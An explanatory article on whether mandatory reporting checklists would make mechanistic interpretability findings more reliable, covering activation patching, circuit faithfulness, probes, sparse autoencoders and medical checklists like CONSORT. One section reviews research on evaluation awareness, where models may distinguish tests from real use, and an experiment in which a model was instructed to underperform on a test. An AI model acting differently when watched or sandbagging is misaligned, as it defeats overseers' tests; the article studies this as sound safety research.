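# Would mandatory reporting checklists make interpretability research more reliable?

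## Interpretability claims, reliability and reporting checklists

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained AI models compute their outputs. Researchers examine the numbers that pass between a neural network's layers and publish claims about which internal parts produce which behaviour. Later work corrected or narrowed several of the best-known claims. In 2026 some researchers proposed that authors disclose a fixed set of facts about every such claim. Medicine has used similar lists of required disclosures, called reporting checklists, since the 1990s. Most of the evidence on whether a mandatory checklist would make interpretability findings more reliable comes from biomedicine.

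### What interpretability researchers do

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Developers design the training process that sets the network's parameters, but nobody writes the rules it uses to make predictions or knows quite how it works. Interpretability researchers work with the network's activations, which are the values it computes on the way from input to output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, describes one main approach as reverse engineering, in which researchers split the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and then test the hypothesis. The review counts a network's decisions as understood when researchers can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach some other goal, such as controlling it.

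A mechanistic claim is a statement that particular internal parts of a model produce a particular behaviour. For example, Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have stored a direct link from Dallas to Austin, or it might first identify Texas and then its capital. Anthropic's researchers concluded that it takes the two steps, according to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. They found internal representations of "Texas" and of "say a capital" that together led to "Austin". They tested such claims by changing the model's internal values. With the prompt "the opposite of small is", they replaced the values that represented "antonym" with values that represented "synonym", and the model answered "little" instead of "large".

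That swap is closely related to activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another and see whether the output changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, expresses a component's effect as the model's score on some measure in the untouched run minus its score with the component's activations replaced. A large difference is evidence that the component matters for that output.

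A circuit is a subset of a model's components, and the connections between them, that researchers say carries out a behaviour. One well-studied circuit continues repeated sequences. In the sequence A B C A B, one component marks each item with the identity of the item before it, so C is marked with B. At the second B, another component locates the item marked with B, which is C, and predicts that C comes next. To test a proposed circuit, researchers disable the rest of the model and measure how much of the behaviour remains, which is called faithfulness. If the whole model scores 10 on some measure and the circuit alone scores 8, the circuit's faithfulness is 80%, though researchers calculate faithfulness in several ways.

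Probes and sparse autoencoders describe a model's activations without changing them. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from the activations, such as whether a word is a noun. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct the activations by combining a few features from a large set. Researchers hope each feature will match one recognisable concept. Steering is an intervention in which researchers add a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs and watch whether its behaviour shifts, for instance towards refusing requests. Barez and colleagues count an analysis as mechanistic only if it intervenes on the model's internals, because a successful probe shows that information is present but not whether the model uses it.

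### What it takes for a finding to be reliable

"Reliable" can mean three things, and a finding can meet one without meeting the others. A finding reproduces if other people get the same result from the same data and code. It replicates if they get a consistent result from new data, prompts, random seeds or models. Third, the conclusion has to follow from the result, and rerunning the experiment can't establish that.

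Research on "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use, shows how a finding can hold up when repeated and still leave its conclusion in doubt. This ability worries safety researchers because a test is worthless if a model behaves well only while being tested. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. Each probe was the difference between the model's average activations on examples associated with testing and its average activations on examples associated with real use. On a separate set of prompts, their preferred probe scored 0.816, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Classifiers that used only the length of the prompt, or its count of special characters, scored below 0.6. Nguyen and colleagues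 took these results as a sign that current models internally represent the distinction between testing and deployment.

The result should be straightforward to reproduce, because the code and data are public and the experiments take about 40 hours on one graphics processor. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) applied the same method and datasets to 15 models from four families and found the signal again. They also reported that it grows predictably with model size, although their main analysis excluded the Qwen family because its results were anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) covers 11 models from three families, including Qwen. The signal was detectable, but the law relating it to size did not hold. It is therefore worth checking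 which claim a replication supports.

The probe may be detecting the format of a prompt instead of its purpose, because test prompts tend to be multiple-choice questions or set problems, while everyday requests are loose and conversational. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions against real user requests, then rewrote user requests in exam layout without making them tests. The probe flagged 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone without changing the layout had almost no effect. A new probe, trained on data that no longer tied layout to purpose, flagged 7.2% of the exam-layout requests.

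This does not refute Nguyen and colleagues. Devbunova used different prompts and one much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, and does not claim that models lack evaluation awareness. The original study's preferred probe was also trained on pairs of examples with identical layout, so it could not have learned the shortcut from its training data. Layout could still have affected the probe's accuracy through the prompts used to score it, and Nguyen and colleagues' own inspection suggests that it did. Prompts classified as tests often had more structure or formatting, and everyday maths questions that resembled benchmark problems triggered the probe. Their conclusion may well be true, but the probe's accuracy does not establish it while layout could explain that accuracy.

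A model can also represent something without using it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed that models can encode linguistic properties that their task does not require. Nguyen and colleagues instructed the model to underperform on a test of hazardous knowledge, then steered it with their probe directions to see whether the lost accuracy would return. Steering recovered less than 5% of it. A failed steering attempt is weak evidence, since the direction or the strength may have been wrong, but it does not support the idea that the probe had found the part of the model that governs such behaviour.

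*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent emotional responses in a dead fish, has useful vocabulary for the difference. Estimation error is the scatter that comes from a particular dataset, random seed or choice of settings, and researchers can reduce it with more runs and proper statistics. Those methods don't fix a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made. If a probe measures layout but a paper uses it to make claims about awareness of testing, a thousand more prompts of the same kind will only measure layout more precisely.

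Drawing a causal conclusion from a result requires an identification assumption, a condition that must hold for the experiment to support the claim. For example, activation patching supports a claim about a particular pathway only if the patch does not activate another, dormant pathway that produces the same output. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), one of the disclosure proposals, states that "validation is not identification." A circuit can score high on faithfulness on every seed even when the assumption behind the causal claim is false.

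### What a reporting checklist is

Medical research had a related problem earlier. Reports of clinical trials often left out details that readers need to judge the results, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments, who knew which patient got what, and how many patients dropped out. CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), first published in 1996, lists what a report of a randomised trial should contain. Hundreds of guidelines for other kinds of study have followed, according to *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020). One of them, ARRIVE (Animal Research: Reporting of In Vivo Experiments), dates from 2010 and covers animal studies.

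The items are specific. One in CONSORT covers the "method used to generate the random allocation sequence", and an adequate answer names the software or procedure. Another covers blinding, which means keeping patients, doctors or assessors from knowing who received which treatment. It begins "If done, who was blinded", so researchers who blinded nobody can satisfy it by saying so. A reporting checklist requires only that disclosure, whereas a conduct standard would require them to blind the assessors.

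In interpretability, rules of conduct and rules of reporting are easy to confuse. Barez and colleagues list six standards for research with probes. One of them, to keep the probe as simple as possible unless extra complexity is justified, is a rule of conduct. Another is to report a control-task baseline, which means retraining the probe on random labels to see how much of its accuracy comes from the probe's own flexibility. This is in effect a conduct standard too, even though it is worded as a reporting one, because nobody can report a baseline without having run it. A pure reporting standard would accept "we ran no control task" as a complete answer. That makes it easier for a journal or conference to impose, but it can also leave the research unchanged.

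Policies also differ in strength. A journal can endorse a checklist by recommending that authors follow it, require it by making them submit a completed copy with their manuscript, or check it by having someone compare the answers with the paper. Suppose an author marks the blinding item as done, but the manuscript says only that the trial was "double-blind". A journal that only requires the form would accept this, but an editor who checks it would see that the manuscript doesn't say who was blinded and send it back. Medical researchers have tested policies of this kind in randomised trials.

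### From a checklist item to a sounder finding

A reporting mandate can improve reliability only indirectly, through several steps. For example, a checklist item for probing papers might read, "List every way in which the two sets of prompts differ, apart from the property that the probe is meant to detect." For this item to make findings more reliable, all of the following have to happen.

1. The item is clear enough that authors and checkers agree on what counts as an answer. "Discuss the limitations of your data" would fail here, because almost any sentence satisfies it.
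2. The author gives a true answer. An author who never looked at layout may write "none" in perfectly good faith.
3. Somebody checks the answer against the paper, and ideally against the prompts. Without this, little stands in the way of box-ticking, which is completing a checklist when the paper or the research does not match the answers.
4. The published paper becomes fuller. The usual measure is adherence, the share of checklist items that the paper in fact reports. A candid answer on a form in the journal's files does nothing for readers if the article stays the same.
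5. The research gets better. An author who expects the item may balance the layout of the prompts before training the probe. One who first sees the checklist on the day of submission, with the experiments finished, can only describe the flaw.
6. Findings hold up more often. This depends on whether the item concerns something that makes findings fail. A perfectly enforced item about random seeds would have done nothing about exam layout.

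A failure at any step removes the benefit after it. If each of the six steps succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, the whole chain would succeed about one time in four. The steps are surely not independent, since an author who expects a check has more reason to answer carefully, so this figure only illustrates how quickly a plausible policy can lose its effect.

A checklist can still help readers if it leads to fuller papers but not better experiments. A reader who learns that every test prompt was multiple-choice can discount the conclusion at once, without waiting for someone else to publish the control experiment. Effects beyond reporting are also much harder to observe. Anyone with the published papers can count reported items, but finding out whether the findings hold up takes new experiments.

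## How interpretability findings fail and what the papers leave out

Problems have emerged with several well-known interpretability results since publication, and a reporting checklist would have helped with some of them much more than others. Sometimes an author knows a relevant detail but leaves it out, and a checklist item would put it in the paper. Sometimes an author skips a check that the field already recommends. A checklist item can reveal the omission, but someone still has to run the check. And sometimes nobody has described the problem yet, so no checklist would cover it.

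### A circuit published with its gaps

In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes such sentences correctly. They proposed that the model finds the names, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the one that remains. They traced this procedure to a circuit of 26 attention heads, components that move information between word positions.

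Their main measure was the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the two names. The whole model averaged 3.56. When they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average value, the circuit came within 0.46 of that, a faithfulness of 87%.

A circuit can score high on faithfulness even if it leaves out a second mechanism. If a model runs two identical circuits in parallel, either one alone will look like the full explanation. Wang and colleagues described this problem and tested for it by removing the same heads from their proposed circuit and from the whole model, then comparing performance. The circuit and the model performed similarly when the researchers removed heads at random or one functional group at a time. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging set of heads to remove, the gap between the two scores reached 3.09, most of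 the model's original score. A simpler circuit, which they built for comparison, came within 0.1 of the whole model, making it more faithful than the proposed circuit, but it did about as badly in the worst-case search.

The paper acknowledges other gaps. When the researchers disabled the heads that copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads did the copying instead. They skipped some checks on two groups of heads for lack of time. They also did not work out what the model's other main components, its MLP layers, contribute, although the model could not do the task when every MLP layer except the first was disabled.

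Some evidence also supports the circuit. If the model works by detecting the repeated name, passages that repeat both names should cause more errors. On such passages, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit.

A checklist would have added little here because the paper already reported the information about completeness that a checklist would likely require, including some that was unflattering.

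### An illusion that nobody had described

Later criticism concerned a finer-grained version of activation patching, in which researchers copy a component's activations from one run to another along a single direction rather than in full. They search for the direction that best changes the output as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this search can succeed for the wrong reason.

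Their smallest example is a network with three internal units that copies its input to its output. Given an input of 1, the units hold 1, 0 and 1. The output ignores the first unit, doubles the second and adds the third, which gives 1. In normal use only the third unit affects the output, because the second is always 0. The example then patches from a run on 5 into the run on 1, along a direction that mixes the first two units equally. The first unit differs by 4 between the runs, and the patch splits that difference evenly, adding 2 to each of the two units, which become 3 and 2. The output is now twice 2 plus 1, or 5, the same as if the input had been changed to 5, even though the patch left the third unit unchanged.

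Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the two-name task. They chose an MLP layer that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little. Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name, but patching one optimised direction within it removed 46.7% of that preference. Part of this direction could not affect the layer's output, and removing that part reduced the effect to 13.5%. They also found a direction in the residual stream, the channel that carries information between layers, that removed 140.7% of the preference, enough to reverse it on average. After the same correction, it still removed 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues relied on the circuit to judge which of their own results to believe, so their work did not overturn it.

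Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the direction-finding method, dispute the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the correction to the third unit of the toy network, which does carry the input. Patching that unit from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 correctly gives 5, but after the correction it gives 1.8, so the test would reject the right answer. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the labels in their toy example are somewhat artificial, since rotating the coordinates of the hidden layer can swap them. They argued that swapping them this way in a real model would require mixing activations from different components. The central disagreement is whether a pathway whose effects normally cancel out belongs to the model's mechanism. Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that nearly every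 such layer contains a pathway of this kind that belongs to the mechanism.

The two groups also read the GPT-2 result differently. The patch in the MLP layer cut the model's preference for one name over the other by nearly half, but changed which name it preferred in only 4.2% of cases. Wu, Geiger and colleagues interpreted the 4.2% figure as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues gave more weight to the reduced preference, because several components often contribute to the same behavior, and three with effects that large could together change the answer. Readers can weigh both arguments because the original paper reported both measures.

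Before 2023, an author might have responded to a general checklist item on assumptions by writing that the patch was assumed to act through the model's usual pathway. But nobody would have learned from that item how an optimised direction could violate the assumption, or how to check. A checklist written today could help later papers by including an item for the effect after the correction, with the caveat that a large drop is not conclusive.

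### Comparisons missing from autoencoder studies

Researchers who train a sparse autoencoder have to decide how many features it can use. If the features were the model's basic units, a larger autoencoder would find the same ones as a smaller one, and perhaps some that the smaller one missed. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using eight autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2 small that ranged from 768 to 98,304 features.

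Leask and colleagues compared features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, and treated a feature as new if its closest match scored below 0.7. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 (43%) had no close match in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding the unmatched features to the smaller autoencoder reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so they carried information that it had missed. The percentage of unmatched features depends on the cutoff, which the researchers set at 0.4 for a second model, Gemma 2 2B.

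Features in large autoencoders could also be divided. A feature for Albert Einstein split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. The training method rewards using few features at once, so a large autoencoder can score better by learning "blue square" as one feature than by combining "blue" with "square". Leask and colleagues concluded that no single autoencoder size yields a unique and complete list of basic units, and recommended choosing a size to suit the task.

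A simple repeat of an autoencoder study could miss that the features depend on the autoencoder's size. Two autoencoders of the same size matched on 94% of features, so someone who copied the original settings would probably report a successful replication. That figure may not hold in general, since Barez and colleagues list instability across random seeds among the method's known failures. Earlier studies had already shown signs of the dependence on size. A feature had split into three in a larger autoencoder, and a larger autoencoder had features for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. A checklist item could therefore have asked whether a reported feature also appears at other sizes, and "We trained only one size" would have been a useful answer.

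The case for disclosure is even stronger for automated scoring. Autoencoders produce too many features for people to inspect, so researchers have one language model describe the text that activates a feature. They then measure how well a model can use that description to predict where the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried this on open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings the trained and random versions received similar scores. A control that gave the model random noise in place of each word scored near chance, so the scores carried some information, but they did not show that a feature came from anything the model had learned.

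This does not mean that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. Features in the random models tended to respond to one or a few specific words, while those in the trained models became less tied to particular words in later layers. The usual scores did not detect this difference. The paper's current title attributes the problem to the metrics, but its earlier title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, was broader. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists the paper under that earlier title.

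Comparing a trained model with a random one was already an established check. A 2018 study of image models had used it to show that some popular explanation methods gave similar results whether or not the model had been trained. A 2023 autoencoder study had also used it, on a single-layer model, and found that the scores distinguished the trained model from the random one. Heap and colleagues found that this gap narrowed in larger models, so the 2023 result was weak support for skipping the check. Of the failures described here, a checklist would most plausibly have exposed this one, since an item such as "report the score on a randomised copy of the model, or state that you did not compute it" would have been easy to write and verify.

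The text used to train an autoencoder is even easier to report, because the author always knows it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a refusal feature that researchers had identified from chat-formatted data. The feature failed to carry over when they ran the same model on ordinary web text. Naming the data would help readers see that such a feature might not work elsewhere, though it would not make the feature more general.

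### Two explanations for the same networks

Disclosure helps much less when what is missing is a better theory, as with research on small networks trained on group operations. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into another, such as the whole numbers under addition, or the reorderings of five objects, applied one after another. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that networks consistently learn one algorithm for these operations, based on a branch of mathematics that represents group members as matrices. They checked the explanation by disabling parts of the networks. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) proposed a rival explanation based on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one.

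Both papers passed peer review. According to *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), the two papers' conclusions contradicted each other until a third paper, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), brought them under one framework. Each had been partly right, but differences in experimental method had made them hard to compare.

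No checklist item could have required the first group to rule out an explanation that nobody had yet proposed. More detail on methods might have helped readers see earlier why the two accounts differed, but researchers needed new theory to settle the matter. Lan and colleagues use the case to argue that review should continue after publication, so that replications and objections stay attached to a paper.

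### Prompts, seeds and metrics

GPT-2 small's reported performance on the name-prediction task varies widely with how researchers measure it. Wang and colleagues reported that the model ranked the right name above the other one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples. Wu, Geiger and colleagues reported 91.6%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which reuses the task to study the model's mistakes, reports 79.7% accuracy and describes roughly 80% as normal.

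These figures may all be correct. Wang and colleagues compared only the two names, and the model gave the right one an average probability of 49%, so some other word could have come first on many prompts. The prompts may also have differed. But nobody can tell from the percentages alone whether the 2026 result agrees with the 2022 one. An author could give the scoring rule and the set of prompts in one sentence.

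The same choices can change the explanation. Lan and colleagues warn that measuring raw scores instead of probabilities can change the ranking of a model's most important components, and that activation patching gives different results with different replacement prompts. They also cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who argue that several distinct circuits can match the same behaviour equally well. If they are right, even a circuit that stays the same under every change of prompt and metric could be only one of several adequate explanations.

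Random seeds affect some parts of a claim more than others. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, examined attention heads that look back at the immediately preceding word, in nine training runs of each of four Pythia models. These heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps in all four models, but their location in the network varied considerably more. A claim that such heads emerge early would therefore probably hold in a new training run, while a claim about a specific head in a specific layer might not. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the study does not show how they affect the model's output.

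Authors know how many models and seeds their study covered, so they could easily answer a checklist item on this. Their answers would often show that a general claim rests on little evidence. The item would be less informative for a study like Wang and colleagues', whose title already names the single model it explains.

### The Lin and Liu audit

These cases come from a handful of prominent papers. As part of their argument for a disclosure rule, Lin and Liu tried to find out how common one kind of omission is. They looked for stated identification assumptions, and for what they call validation metric substitution, where a paper uses a measure such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions behind it.

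One coder first assessed ten papers, including their main texts. Two coders then independently assessed 30 papers using only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and research area. Cohen's kappa measures their agreement and is 0 if they agree no more often than by chance, and 1 if they always agree.

| What the coders looked for | Ten papers, one coder | Thirty papers, two coders | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
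| Type of claim in the abstract | 2 explicitly causal without a stated basis, 8 implicitly causal | 18 to 22 implicitly causal | 0.56 |
| Identification assumptions | No dedicated section in any; 6 with partial discussion, 4 with none | No dedicated section in any | 0.26 |
| A test that could count against the claim | No full test; 3 with partial sensitivity analysis, 7 with nothing | – | 0.52 |
| A validation metric in place of assumptions | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no | 19 to 26 yes | 0.43 |

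The range of 19 to 26 comes from two ways of settling disagreements between the coders. In the smaller audit, only two papers clearly separated metrics from assumptions, and both were written to criticise existing methods.

Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand and say that the results do not estimate how common the problem is in the field. The larger audit is less informative about this than its size suggests, because its coders read only abstracts. An abstract cannot contain a dedicated section on assumptions, so the coders were bound to find none. They also could not know whether a paper that mentioned faithfulness in its abstract discussed its assumptions later. Lin and Liu defend the approach on the grounds that readers see abstracts first. This is a fair reason to want clearer abstracts, but it doesn't show what the full papers omit. The evidence on that comes from ten papers read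 by one person, and six of the ten discussed their assumptions to some extent.

The two coders gave the same answer about assumptions for only 57% of papers, when chance alone would have produced about 42%. They disagreed over whether informal remarks about limitations count as partial disclosure. Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement strengthens their case, because it shows that papers do not state assumptions in a recognisable form. It could equally mean that the rubric was unclear, and reading only abstracts probably made agreement harder. When a further coder reviewed the 30 papers, agreement with the settled codes on this question was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.08. Whichever explanation is right, a journal that used the same wording in a checklist would have trouble enforcing it consistently.

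The audit's descriptions of individual papers also need checking against the originals. Lin and Liu write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 attention heads, when the circuit has 26, and that they never addressed the possibility of parallel pathways. In fact, Wang and colleagues used parallel circuits as their running example, designed a test around them and reported that their own circuit failed the hardest version of that test. The audit nevertheless codes the paper as having no test that could count against its claim. Lin and Liu also say that about a third of the features in Leask and colleagues' study were unmatched, but the study does not contain that figure.

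The argument that a causal claim needs stated assumptions still holds. Wang and colleagues did not list theirs in one place, and a numbered list might have prevented Lin and Liu's mistake. But the mistake shows that readers can miss a published limitation even when they are looking for that kind of disclosure.

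## What a checklist for mechanistic claims would ask

Recent proposals for disclosure in interpretability differ considerably in what researchers would have to report. Lin and Liu want authors to explain why their experiments support a causal conclusion. Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for evaluating claims about circuits, puts more weight on measurements and their margins of error. Lan and colleagues suggest some guidelines but mainly propose a way for researchers to write and revise them together.

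### Assumptions behind a causal claim

Lin and Liu recommend that machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML add five requirements to their submission checklists. Authors would have to:

1. state in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim or reporting an association;
2. name the identification strategy, meaning the method and reasoning that connect the experiment to the causal claim;
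3. list their assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each one and any evidence for it;
4. for each core assumption, provide a test, an analysis of how the conclusions would change if it were false, or a statement of what finding would count against it;
5. discuss how the conclusions change if the key assumptions fail.

The idea comes from econometrics, where researchers who claim that schooling raises wages have to explain why their comparison doesn't just reflect differences in family background. Lin and Liu don't ask interpretability researchers to adopt econometric methods. They acknowledge that the custom did not end disputes among economists, but it does let critics know which assumption to attack.

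They also list the assumptions that researchers commonly make when using four methods. One of the methods is causal abstraction, in which researchers write down a simple causal model of a task and then search the network for activations that play the same role as the variables in that model.

| Method | Usual evidence | What the causal claim also assumes | Why the evidence is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
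| Activation patching | The output changes after a patch | The chosen components cover every pathway that matters; the patch does not activate a dormant one; the metric captures the behaviour | The effect may travel through a dormant or parallel pathway |
| Sparse autoencoders | Behaviour changes when researchers turn a feature up | The features are the model's own basic units; each stands for one concept; none that matters is missing | A feature can affect behaviour without being a basic unit |
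| Causal abstraction | Swapping activations has the effect that the simple model predicts | The match is real and holds under intervention | The search may have found a spurious match |
| Probing with ablation | Behaviour changes, or doesn't, after researchers disable some neurons | The information sits in those neurons; disabling them removes all of it; the change reflects the concept under study | If nothing changes, the information may be spread across other neurons |

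According to Mechanistic Validity, Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that an unrestricted search can find near-perfect but spurious matches even in a network with random weights.

Lin and Liu sketch how the protocol would apply to Wang and colleagues' name-prediction circuit. Wang and colleagues would list the three patching assumptions from the table and give the logit difference as their metric. Their worst-case test counts against the first assumption, that the circuit covers every pathway that matters. An honest answer to the fifth requirement would therefore narrow the claim, perhaps to say that these heads account for most of the behavior on ordinary prompts. The paper already reported this limitation, but the protocol would put it next to the claim.

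Authors could avoid the protocol by dropping causal words. Lin and Liu accept this, since they want the rule to cover only papers that use causal language. If an author then makes only a descriptive claim, the rule has worked. But much of the field's vocabulary sounds causal without committing anyone to a particular claim. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that "circuit", "feature" and "mechanism" refer to different quantities in different papers. An author could describe "a circuit associated with verb agreement", and most readers would still conclude that the circuit produces the agreement. Lin and Liu's ban on ambiguous abstracts partly addresses this, but a reviewer would have to decide what counts as ambiguous. A rule that applied whenever researchers intervened on a model would be harder to avoid, because the methods section shows whether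 they did.

Authors may also paste the same paragraph into every paper. Lin and Liu reply that reviewers should receive guidance on telling substantive answers from perfunctory ones. But they also supply templates for authors to copy into their methods sections, which seems likely to make the problem worse. A standard list of patching assumptions applies to every patching paper, so it reveals little about any one of them. Answers to the fourth and fifth requirements are harder to copy, because good ones depend on the paper's own results. *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes a similar disclosure for AI-assisted science, called a mechanism card. Its most useful item may be a statement of which parts of the mechanism the evidence determines and which remain open.

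### An invented claim, item by item

A small example shows how much depends on the wording of an item. It uses a definition of faithfulness from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods:

faithfulness = (circuit score − ablated score) ÷ (full-model score − ablated score)

Ablating a component means disabling it, usually by replacing its output with something uninformative. The ablated score is the model's score with every component ablated. A circuit with this score has a faithfulness of 0, and one with the full model's score has a faithfulness of 1, or 100%.

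In an invented example, researchers claim that eight attention heads determine whether a small language model writes "is" or "are". To test this, they keep the eight heads and replace every other component's output with its average over many prompts (mean ablation). They score each version of the model by the logit difference between the right verb and the wrong one. The full model averages 3.5, the fully ablated model 0.2, and the eight-head circuit 3.1. The circuit's faithfulness is therefore (3.1 − 0.2) ÷ (3.5 − 0.2), or 88%.

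A second team uses resample ablation, which replaces each of those outputs with the output from another randomly chosen prompt. The circuit's score falls to 2.0. If the ablated score is still 0.2, faithfulness is 1.8 ÷ 3.3, or 55%.

The table gives truthful answers that the first team could have written on a checklist.

| Item | Answer | Would a reader learn about the 55%? |
|---|---|---|
| Did you test the circuit by ablation? | Yes. | No |
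| Give a 95% interval from 100 resamplings of the prompts, and the result on three separate sets of prompts. | 86% to 90%; 87%, 88% and 89%. | No, because every run used mean ablation |
| Name the ablation method and the prompts used for it. | Mean ablation, averaged over 500 prompts. | No, but the reader would know what to vary |
| State your assumptions and what would count against them. | We assume that the result does not depend on mean ablation. A much lower score under another method would count against this. | No, but the answer identifies the missing test |
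| List every ablation method you tried, with its result. | Mean ablation, 88%. We tried no others. | Only if the team had tried resample ablation |
| Report faithfulness under at least three ablation methods. | Mean, 88%; resample, 55%; zero, 47%. | Yes |

The item about intervals could mislead a reader by making the 88% look secure, even though it sounds the most rigorous. The answer about assumptions would satisfy Lin and Liu's fourth requirement, which a team can meet by stating what would count against an assumption instead of testing it. Only the last item guarantees that the lower figure appears, because it requires the team to run more experiments.

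Authors should also report the three scores that go into the formula. Suppose the second team had taken its replacement outputs only from prompts that call for the other verb. The fully ablated model would then favour the wrong verb, with a score of perhaps −3.0, and a circuit score of 2.0 would give a faithfulness of 5.0 ÷ 6.5, or 77%. Some researchers skip the subtraction and divide the circuit's score by the full model's, which gives 57%. The same circuit score can therefore be reported as a faithfulness of 55%, 57% or 77%.

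### How much the ablation method matters in practice

Real results vary even more than the invented ones. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested Wang and colleagues' circuit. The original method had given a score of 87%. Other methods gave scores above 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the whole model's did, or below 0%, meaning that it favored the wrong name. Miller and colleagues thought the test that best matched the original hypothesis was to ablate the connections outside the circuit and distinguish between word positions, as the circuit does. That test gave a median score well over 100%.

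Even the order of the arithmetic affected the circuit's measured faithfulness. Suppose the full model scores 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit scores 3 and 1.5. The circuit's average is 90% of the model's. But if researchers calculate a percentage for each prompt first, they get 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the scores first. When Miller and colleagues calculated the percentages first, the circuit's faithfulness was substantially higher.

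Two ablation methods can give very different results without either being wrong. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny network built to run a known program, which calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection in the network carries information about each character's position. This information is the same for every input, so resample ablation, which replaces the output with one from another input, leaves it intact and the connection appears unnecessary. Zero ablation, which replaces the output with zeros, destroys the information and makes the connection essential. Three automated methods for finding circuits seemed to make mistakes when Miller and colleagues scored them against the zero-ablation answer, but all three scored perfectly against the resample-ablation answer.

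The choice of ablation therefore partly determines what the circuit has to explain. Mechanistic Validity recommends reading every faithfulness score as recovery under a particular ablation method on a particular set of prompts. Authors could report their results that way without extra work, and the invented team would then write "88% under mean ablation" in its abstract. A reader who saw both 88% and 55% would still need to know which question the team meant to answer.

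### Facts, judgements and extra experiments

The cheapest items cover facts that the authors already know and that others can verify from the code, such as random seeds, prompts and settings. Miller and colleagues identify six for an ablation experiment:

- how finely the researchers divide the model into components
- whether they ablate components or the connections between them
- what they use as a replacement
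- which word positions they ablate
- whether they remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one
- whether they ablate the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

The last of these is easy to get wrong. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the name-prediction circuit correctly gives 87% as the performance that remains when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. It then uses the same figure for the performance lost when they ablate the circuit itself, which is a different experiment.

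Most authors would not think to report some of the facts a checklist would ask for. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step in simple logical proofs. They then tested whether an ordinary version of a model and a version with 75% of its weights fixed at zero used the same circuit. The ten highest-ranked attention heads in each overlapped heavily, but many heads had tied for a place, and a fixed rule had decided which ones to include. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. A rule that always prefers the lower-numbered head, for example, would tend to pick the same heads in both models whether or not the models work alike. Comparing groups of connections instead of heads also gave low overlap, sometimes close to chance.

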